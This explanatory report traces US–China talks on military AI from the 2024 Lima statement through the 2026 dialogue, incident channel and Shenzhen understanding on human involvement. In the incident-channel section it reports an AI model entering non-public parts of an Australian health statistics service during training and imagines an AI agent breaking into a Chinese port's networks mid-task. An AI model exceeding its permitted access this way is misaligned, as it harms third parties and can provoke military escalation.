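# US–China talks on military AI under the second Trump administration

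## What Trump inherited, and how the talks lapsed in 2025

As of December 2026, the United States and China are again talking about military AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times during the year and revived a government dialogue on AI. In Shenzhen in November, they reached what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described as an agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

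When Trump took office in January 2025, the two governments had held only one meeting of officials on AI and had agreed on only one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. Neither government renounced the sentence or acted on it during 2025.

### Why two nuclear powers would discuss military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for anything from sorting satellite pictures and planning supply runs to selecting and attacking targets. Most of it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but diplomats keep returning to them because a mistake there would do the most harm. China had about 500 warheads in early 2024, against 3,708 in the American stockpile, according to a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* estimate cited by RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies. The Chinese figure had been 350 in 2021.

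The concern is nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, observed that AI speeds up decisions and improves attack warning and targeting, but also introduces weaknesses that raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, a nuclear war that neither side set out to start.

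The simplest problem is speed. If one side's software can turn sensor data into a recommended strike within minutes, the other side's leaders have reason to fear that they will have less time to think, and may loosen their own procedures to keep up. A separate danger is that one side misreads the other's intentions. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, pointed out that if one country can use AI to find and follow another's nuclear forces, the second country may doubt its second-strike capability, its ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. The natural response is to build more weapons. China has more cause for this worry than the United States because its arsenal is smaller, even if Washington does not intend to threaten China's forces. AI systems can also be wrong. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on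 Military Use of AI*, reported that many experts, including former military officials, see a risk that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that inform a launch decision.

The Federation of American Scientists also noted that AI could help by processing radar and satellite signals faster, which would give leaders more time. This is partly why neither government has offered to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, and why the talks have focused on "human control", the requirement that a person makes or can stop a given decision.

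The term covers several different arrangements. The Arms Control Association, in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, cites the Pentagon's 2012 definition, under which a human is "in the loop" when a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop an attack, but the weapon can begin one without that person's approval. Neither definition deals with what happens before the decision. A president who orders a launch because software has mistaken a satellite launch for a missile attack has formally kept control. Whether that should count is the main question left open in nearly every text described below.

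### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments' experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the US delegation, which also included the Commerce Department. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

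That choice of people partly explains why the meeting produced so little on military AI. The delegations also brought different grievances. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, Beijing supported a leading role for the United Nations and objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI sector, which in practice meant mainly the export controls on advanced chips. No diplomat in the room could have traded those controls away. China-US Focus, in *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), reported no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, and had expected none. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

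Biden and Xi themselves produced the more lasting result when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to weigh the risks of AI in the military field and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to a news report that Dawn carried the next day.

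At Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's own policy, set out in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, was broader. It kept a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use, which also covers warning and intelligence before the decision and carrying out the order after it. The two leaders set no limit on AI in early warning, in tracking the other side's submarines or in recommending targets, and they promised only prudence on conventional weapons.

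The two governments signed nothing in Lima. The statement consists of matching passages in their separate summaries of a conversation, and it doesn't define its terms, provide a way to check compliance or set a timetable for further work. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the principle as a starting point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he told reporters that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a longer-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in the field. Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when asked for any assurance that Trump would carry the principle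 on.

### What the January 2025 rescission did and did not undo

On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. That order had governed AI inside the United States. Its best-known provision required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, and other provisions required federal agencies to write standards and guidance. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that directed agencies to review what they had done under the old order and called for an action plan within 180 days.

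None of this affected the Lima statement. Executive orders direct a president's own agencies, and the statement had never depended on one. Trump could have disowned it at any time simply by saying so, but there is no sign that he did.

The American rules on human control of nuclear decisions were in other documents, and they outlasted the order by well over a year. The most exact rule was in a framework that the Biden White House issued in October 2024 under National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), its directive on AI in national security. That framework, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), prohibited removing a human from the loop in actions that inform or execute a presidential decision on nuclear use. Agencies could waive some of the lesser safeguards, but not this one. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, added a weaker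 rule. It made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a president's nuclear decisions. The section covers execution only and attaches no penalty.

The Trump administration kept repeating the principle abroad. On 31 October 2025, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the United Nations, delivered on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, restated it in the full "informing and executing" form. In May 2026 the United States repeated it in its national report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising a human in the loop "in all cases".

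On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that on a plain reading covers the October 2024 framework and its nuclear prohibition. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex that may. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the change on the grounds that NSM-25 had attached "ideological mandates" to the adoption of AI and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors, neither of which concerns nuclear launch. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objected that the new memorandum has no equivalent of the old framework of prohibited uses.

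The United States still holds to the principle in its diplomacy and, in part, in statute, but the only public order that bound every national security agency to it is gone. That loss matters, though less than a change of policy would. It also leaves outsiders, including Chinese planners, with less evidence for judging the US position.

### Two plans in one week

The action plan that Trump had ordered came out on 23 July 2025. The White House grouped its contents under faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and leadership in "international AI diplomacy", by which it meant diplomacy with allies. The administration proposed to export American AI systems to friendly countries, close gaps in the controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write standards and rules for AI. It criticised several of those bodies, including the United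 Nations, for favouring burdensome regulation. It also wanted the armed forces to adopt AI rapidly, with a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. The plan contains no proposal for talks with Beijing on military AI or anything else.

Three days later Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. The Chinese government wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, whereas the Americans wanted to restrain international bodies. The plan's thirteen points cover computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries, but not military AI. Beijing addressed that subject in other papers, such as its arms control white paper of November 2025,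 which called for all relevant weapons to remain under human control and for humans to bear "the ultimate responsibility".

The two plans took opposite positions on where rules should be made. They barely overlapped on military AI, because Washington's plan discussed how to get more of it and Beijing's dealt with other subjects.

The disagreement over venue hardened in the autumn. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) cited the action plan on bringing AI into the armed forces and called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". On 6 November the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. The United States, which had backed a similar text a year earlier, voted against it with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi.

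The General Assembly adopted a second resolution, on AI in nuclear command and control, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nuclear powers' positions on it were closer than their rhetoric would suggest. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine opponents, but not China. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. In a joint explanation that France delivered, the three Western powers affirmed human control over nuclear use but declined to support the resolution, complaining that it gave too little weight to AI's benefits.

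In its *Explanation of vote* on military AI, the United States rejected any UN role in governing AI but said that it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". That position allowed for direct talks with China, but Washington did not publicly pursue them in 2025.

### Busan

The obvious occasion was the meeting between Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first since Trump returned to office, but it was a trade meeting. According to the White House, China would suspend the rare earth export controls it had announced three weeks earlier and buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of the year, then 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspend for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms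 on its blacklists. China's commerce ministry described much the same suspensions but gave no soybean figures.

Only the Chinese readout mentions cooperation on AI. In it, Xi named AI as a field with good prospects for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. Chips came up more than AI did. Trump told reporters on the flight home that the leaders had discussed chips and that China would be talking to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, though not about its most advanced line, Blackwell. According to the American fact sheet, China would also end its investigations of American chip companies. Neither government mentioned military AI or the Lima statement.

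The defence ministers came a little closer to the subject, though neither mentioned AI in public. Pete Hegseth and Admiral Dong Jun met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, and after they spoke again Hegseth announced that they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems. The Chinese ministry's account of the Kuala Lumpur meeting focused on Taiwan. Such channels could carry a message about a malfunctioning drone as well as one about a near-collision at sea, but the idea was not new. The Lima readout had already listed policy talks, maritime safety meetings and contacts between theatre commanders, all restored in the year before Trump took office.

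### Seoul and A Coruña

Outside the United Nations, the main place where governments discuss military AI is REAIM, the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Each summit ends in a non-binding declaration. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China did not (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters). The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories, with neither country among them.

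The *Pathways to Action* contained little that a defence ministry would object to. The REAIM signatories agreed that software which advises commanders should support human judgement, not replace it, that people, not algorithms, bear legal responsibility, and that states might consider crisis communications to prevent unintended escalation. They qualified much of the text with phrases such as "where appropriate" or "consistent with national security".

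The closest thing to an official reason for the American refusal is the US explanation of vote at the UN the previous autumn, which warned against "centralized control" over American forces. That objection concerns UN authority, so it applies poorly to a voluntary declaration drafted outside the UN. A broader loss of interest probably explains more. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published by Just Security, noted that Washington had launched its own declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, followed by working groups, and that this process stopped when the administration changed. A Pentagon strategy of 9 January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and set no limit on military AI beyond "any lawful use".

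China sent Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. In the ministry's readout, Li endorsed human control of weapons, a role for the UN and restraint in the pursuit of military advantage, but did not explain why China would not sign. Jin Liang, a *Beijing Daily* reporter, offered reasons in an article summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Jin argued that the principles were vague, that they would lock in the lead of countries already ahead, and that China needed room to catch up. Jin also thought that both powers feared committing to rules without a way to verify compliance. These arguments are not official positions, though the last is plausible for either government.

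The absence of both powers' signatures also made it easier for other states not to sign. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn noted that both powers had sent much smaller delegations than in 2024, and argued that states unsure of their standing with Washington hesitate to sign principles that a great power might oppose.

At the previous summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States. China did not, as AFP reported in *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline overstates the declaration, which was not legally binding and called for human control and involvement in "all actions" critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. That clause was China's main objection, according to Just Security.

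Yet ten weeks later, in Lima, Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether China's position had moved, he said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one. The wording suggests an answer, because Xi's commitment in Lima covered only the decision itself and not "informing" it, which involves warning systems and intelligence analysis. Xi was also dealing with one other nuclear power rather than joining a list that others had drawn up.

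The outcome at A Coruña supports the idea that the setting mattered. As RSIS pointed out, the drafters there left out nuclear weapons altogether. That removed the clause that had troubled Beijing in Seoul, but China still did not sign.

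## The AI dialogue agreed in Beijing and Washington in 2026

Three months after declining to sign at A Coruña, the United States and China were preparing to talk directly. On 7 May 2026, a week before Trump was due in Beijing, *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi* (Mitchell, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments were considering regular conversations about AI. The *Journal* listed the likely subjects as AI models behaving unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools, which anyone can download and adapt. The Wire China, a business magazine, noted after the summit that neither government had officially confirmed the list.

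### Why Washington agreed to talk

In its first year, the Trump administration described AI as a race that America had to win. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report from the week of the summit, traced the change to Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic. Officials told the paper that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

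Mythos stood out for its ability to break into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that in April Mythos became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended practice network that the institute uses to test hacking skills. A model like that is useful to armed forces, but also to groups that neither government controls. The possibility that such groups could use it gave Washington and Beijing something to discuss while they continued to compete in AI.

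The Mythos explanation comes largely from unnamed officials, but what the administration was doing at home that month supports it. Mitchell reported that the White House was drafting executive orders on AI safety, and that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had suggested putting the most advanced models through an approval process like the one for new drugs. Bessent told Fox News that the government's job was "maintaining safety".

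Trump himself still opposed new limits, although his administration had come to accept exchanging warnings with China, which would do little to hold the United States back in the AI race. Hours before meeting Xi in September, he posted that AI would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology.

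China had a different reason to want the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat the 2024 dialogue as part of stabilising the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, whereas the Americans saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun took a similar line in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), calling the AI talks integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" while restating China's preference for governing AI through the United Nations.

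### The Beijing summit and the finance officials

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The only firm result on AI was an agreement to hold talks. Guo announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. He gave no date or agenda and did not mention armed forces. The leaders also left chip export controls largely alone. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed this partly to Beijing feeling less urgency as it built up its own industry.

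According to the *Journal*, Bessent would lead for the United States. Press reports named Liao Min, a vice finance minister, as his Chinese counterpart. This arrangement replaced the Geneva format, which was led by diplomats and security staff and, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, did not survive the change of administration.

A practical reason for using the economic teams was that the trade negotiators already had a frequent and fairly stable channel, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cited Reuters. The analysis predicted that the AI talks would therefore lean towards trade, export controls and model governance.

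The choice of finance officials is a handicap for military subjects. A treasury secretary can carry a message to the president and press other departments to cooperate, but does not decide how the Pentagon tests a drone or what its targeting software may do. China's finance ministry is even further removed from military decisions, because it sits in the cabinet, while the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Finance officials could agree that a military problem exists and report it to their superiors, but only the two leaders or their defence establishments could commit anyone to a rule about weapons.

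### July, September or both

Reports differ on when the new talks began. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited Reuters sources who expected a first meeting in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Reuters that the two sides might at most agree on some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most advanced). But in November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) described July talks in which Chinese officials had defended their companies' methods.

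Officials most likely discussed AI in July without holding a formal session of the dialogue. On 3 September, Xiao (2026) still counted the Geneva meeting of May 2024 as the last official one in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao is deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and would probably have known of a later one. Four days later, when a reporter asked about talks in the coming weeks, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in communication on AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

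A dispute broke out the next day, 8 September, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means training one model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, which costs far less than working out those answers from scratch. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products.

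China responded at the July talks, according to Reuters, that distillation is a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The dispute is commercial on its face, but it bears on any safety talks because a government has to reveal something about a model to explain how it failed or how engineers tested it, and Washington now suspected that Chinese firms would use such details. Lim and Kok (2026) nonetheless reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

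The September meeting was held at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York on Sunday the 20th, and working-level officials continued the talks on Monday. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. He Lifeng, who is more senior than Liao, led the Chinese side. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which Beijing has most wanted to reopen, were not up for discussion.

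The Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* had reported that the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. No public account shows that anyone discussed autonomous weapons. China's official summary, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on trade and did not mention the American proposal.

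### The two texts of September

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese readout of the Oval Office talks, which Stan quoted, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and not guard against each other, and that AI "must be kept under human control". According to the same readout, Trump agreed that they should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI.

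The White House published its list of the agreed results late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own list the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
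| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel "for SI incidents" | A bilateral channel "for AI incidents" |

The texts match closely enough that officials must have negotiated them together. The most visible difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government kept "AI". The difference matters because engineers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. No drone or target-recognition program in service comes close to that. Read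 literally, an "SI incident" would exclude most accidents with military AI, though the administration's usage suggests that the term covers AI in general.

The phrase "risks and benefits" suits both governments because Washington can use it to talk about dangerous models and Beijing can use it to raise access to technology. The Chinese wording on the date is a little stricter, since an October meeting would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November".

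Neither government's passage on AI mentions weapons, armed forces or nuclear command, and the agreed results do not include Xi's line about human control. Autonomous military systems, the second item on the agenda reported in May, were absent from the published text by September.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, separately from the channel for AI incidents. CBS News judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

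### What an incident channel could do

An AI agent being trained by an American company could, while pursuing some task, break into the computers of a Chinese port that also supplies the navy. A milder incident has already happened. OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but a Chinese naval commander would have plenty of reason to suspect one.

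The port's defenders would see an intruder working from American addresses, perhaps on many machines at once. They could not tell from the traffic alone whether the US military or criminals had sent it, or whether a company had lost control of its software. During a crisis over Taiwan, a cautious officer might assume the Americans were preparing to cripple the port and recommend a counterattack on American networks or move ships out to sea. American commanders would then see those moves without knowing the cause. The Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao's institution at Tsinghua, warned that rivals could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation.

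With a working channel, Washington could send a message within the hour. It could name the company, state that no government agency had ordered the intrusion, list the addresses and accounts the agent had used, and give the time engineers shut it down. Chinese technicians could verify some of this by checking whether the traffic had stopped and whether the addresses matched their logs.

The recipients could not check the most important claim, that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and an intelligence agency caught in the act would send the same message. The channel therefore offers time and a few checkable facts, and it would become more valuable only if earlier messages had turned out to be true. Its value would also depend on the company telling its own government promptly, which a firm worried about its reputation may be slow to do.

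The published descriptions leave most practical questions open. EconoTimes found nothing on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent has described each government warning the other about its own models, but in the port case the Chinese might well notice first and want to ask a question. Neither government has said whether the channel can be used for that. It is also unclear who would report an attack if a criminal group in a third country carried it out with a Chinese model that anyone can download.

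In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compared the idea to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. LaRoche objected that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

It is equally unclear whether the channel covers military incidents. Bessent's original proposal set the threshold at national security events, which would seem to include a drone firing because its software had misidentified a ship. The separate work on military crisis communications suggests that the governments may prefer to leave such a case to their defence ministries. If so, the AI channel would handle civilian systems that cause a military scare, as in the port example, and the military channel would handle weapons. That division would be sensible if the staff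 of the two channels passed messages to one another, but neither government has described such an arrangement.

### The November exchange

Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The last phrase was the closest he came to a military subject. China's public summary of the dialogue listed none of these items. The Chinese outlet ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026) reported that Washington hoped to build the incident channel jointly with China, which suggests that the channel was not yet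 running.

No public record of a separate November session had appeared by 6 December. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not announced a date. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks, but it mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri still described the exchange only as scheduled for that month.

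Officials may have met in Shenzhen without publicity, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Either would fit the September wording, though a conversation between presidents is poorly suited to settling details such as who answers an alert at night.

The public accounts of the New York talks name only economic and trade officials, and there is no record of anyone from the Pentagon or China's defence ministry joining then or later. Even the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions became public through Bessent, in a television interview, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

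## The November 2026 agreement on humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on the role of humans in military AI, which he described as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. Almost everything known about the Shenzhen understanding comes from that interview.

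### What Bessent said

Reuters quoted Bessent describing the agreement in three ways. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is the administration's name for AI) and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

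Taken literally, these wordings would place quite different requirements on an army. "Any military decisions" has no threshold, so it would cover a drone firing at a single truck and even software rerouting a supply convoy. A ban on autonomy in "major military actions" would let machines handle minor ones, but it would apply for as long as a major action lasts, so a person would have to stay in charge after the shooting starts. The sentence about launching an operation is the narrowest because it requires a person only at the start.

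Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". Someone could be "involved" by typing in coordinates or watching a screen, without any power to stop the attack. Reuters also mentioned "other safeguards" without naming any. Bessent was speaking on television, so it would be unfair to hold him to every word. All three versions at least rule out a machine starting a major operation by itself, so that narrow reading is the safest.

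### What Trump and the Chinese government have said

The Chinese government's account of the meeting does not mention military AI. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi had used almost the same words in the Oval Office in September, as Stan reported. China's September readout also recorded Trump agreeing to cooperate on AI, but the Shenzhen readout includes nothing from him on the subject.

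Xi's sentence is broad enough to cover weapons, and Beijing's arms control white paper had called for human control of them a year earlier. Xi could therefore have agreed to what Bessent described without changing China's stated position. That makes Bessent's account believable, but no Chinese official had publicly confirmed it by 6 December.

Trump has been vaguer than Bessent. After the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi had talked about SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. None of the quoted remarks were about armed forces.

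Trump also told Fox News that both leaders supported safety regulation and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). He probably said this before he met Xi. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from 19 November, dates the live interview to the previous night in the United States, which was the morning of the 19th in Shenzhen. In his APEC speech, also before the meeting, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*.

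Trump held a press conference at the White House on the day of Bessent's interview. Ordoñez (2026) reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* that Trump offered little beyond a joint statement. That fits poorly with Bessent's description of the AI agreement as a major achievement.

Bessent's record gives some reason to believe him. After the New York talks in September, he said that China had agreed to a formal communication arrangement with an emergency line for AI safety incidents. The Chinese summary of those talks did not mention this. According to *Beijing Daily*, a *New York Times* reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 24 September whether it was true. Two days later, the Chinese government listed the incident channel among the results of Xi's visit.

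No such text has followed in the more than two weeks since the Shenzhen meeting. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Trump and Xi most likely did discuss the subject, and each said something Bessent could fairly summarise as agreement. There is much less reason to think they settled on a rule that Chinese or American commanders would recognise as an order.

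### Comparison with the leaders' written statements

Trump and Xi did issue a written statement on nuclear weapons that day, after a meeting with Vladimir Putin. The three leaders' joint text appears in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration also covers UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, but it does not mention AI.

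The line about nuclear war dates from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 meeting. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France had last repeated it together in January 2022. A line about human control over nuclear weapons would have been about as easy to include, since Xi had already accepted one in Lima. It is unclear why the leaders left it out. Russia had opposed both UN resolutions on military AI the year before, but so had the United States.

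The two sides may still return to the issue. The new nuclear dialogue is an obvious place to discuss AI in warning and command systems. Xinhua reported that Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and their officials could include the Shenzhen understanding in it.

For now, the understanding is broader than the Lima statement but much less well documented. If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi have extended the idea of keeping humans in military decisions from nuclear weapons to conventional operations. But he used the word "involved", whereas Biden and Xi affirmed human "control". Both governments included that affirmation in their published summaries, so the Lima statement remains the better evidence of what China has accepted.

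### What the two militaries may already do

The United States has a rule on autonomous weapons and China has a diplomatic position. Neither forbids a weapon that picks its own targets.

The American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

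The directive does not specify what level is appropriate or require a human to approve each target. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy set a standard of "any lawful use", which pointed towards looser limits.

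In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn on its own in ways that go beyond what people expect. Analysts usually read this definition as requiring all five. On that reading, a working off switch is enough to make a weapon acceptable, and the ban would cover only weapons that few armed forces would want. China has published no equivalent of the American directive, so outsiders know little about the rules its own forces follow.

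The narrow version of the Shenzhen understanding would change nothing here, because neither country has announced any plan to let software start a major operation by itself. Under the broad version, a person would have to take part in every military decision that a machine makes. Both navies have guns on their warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew would be too slow, and they might have to give up that automatic mode. Neither government has suggested doing so, which is another reason to prefer the narrow reading.

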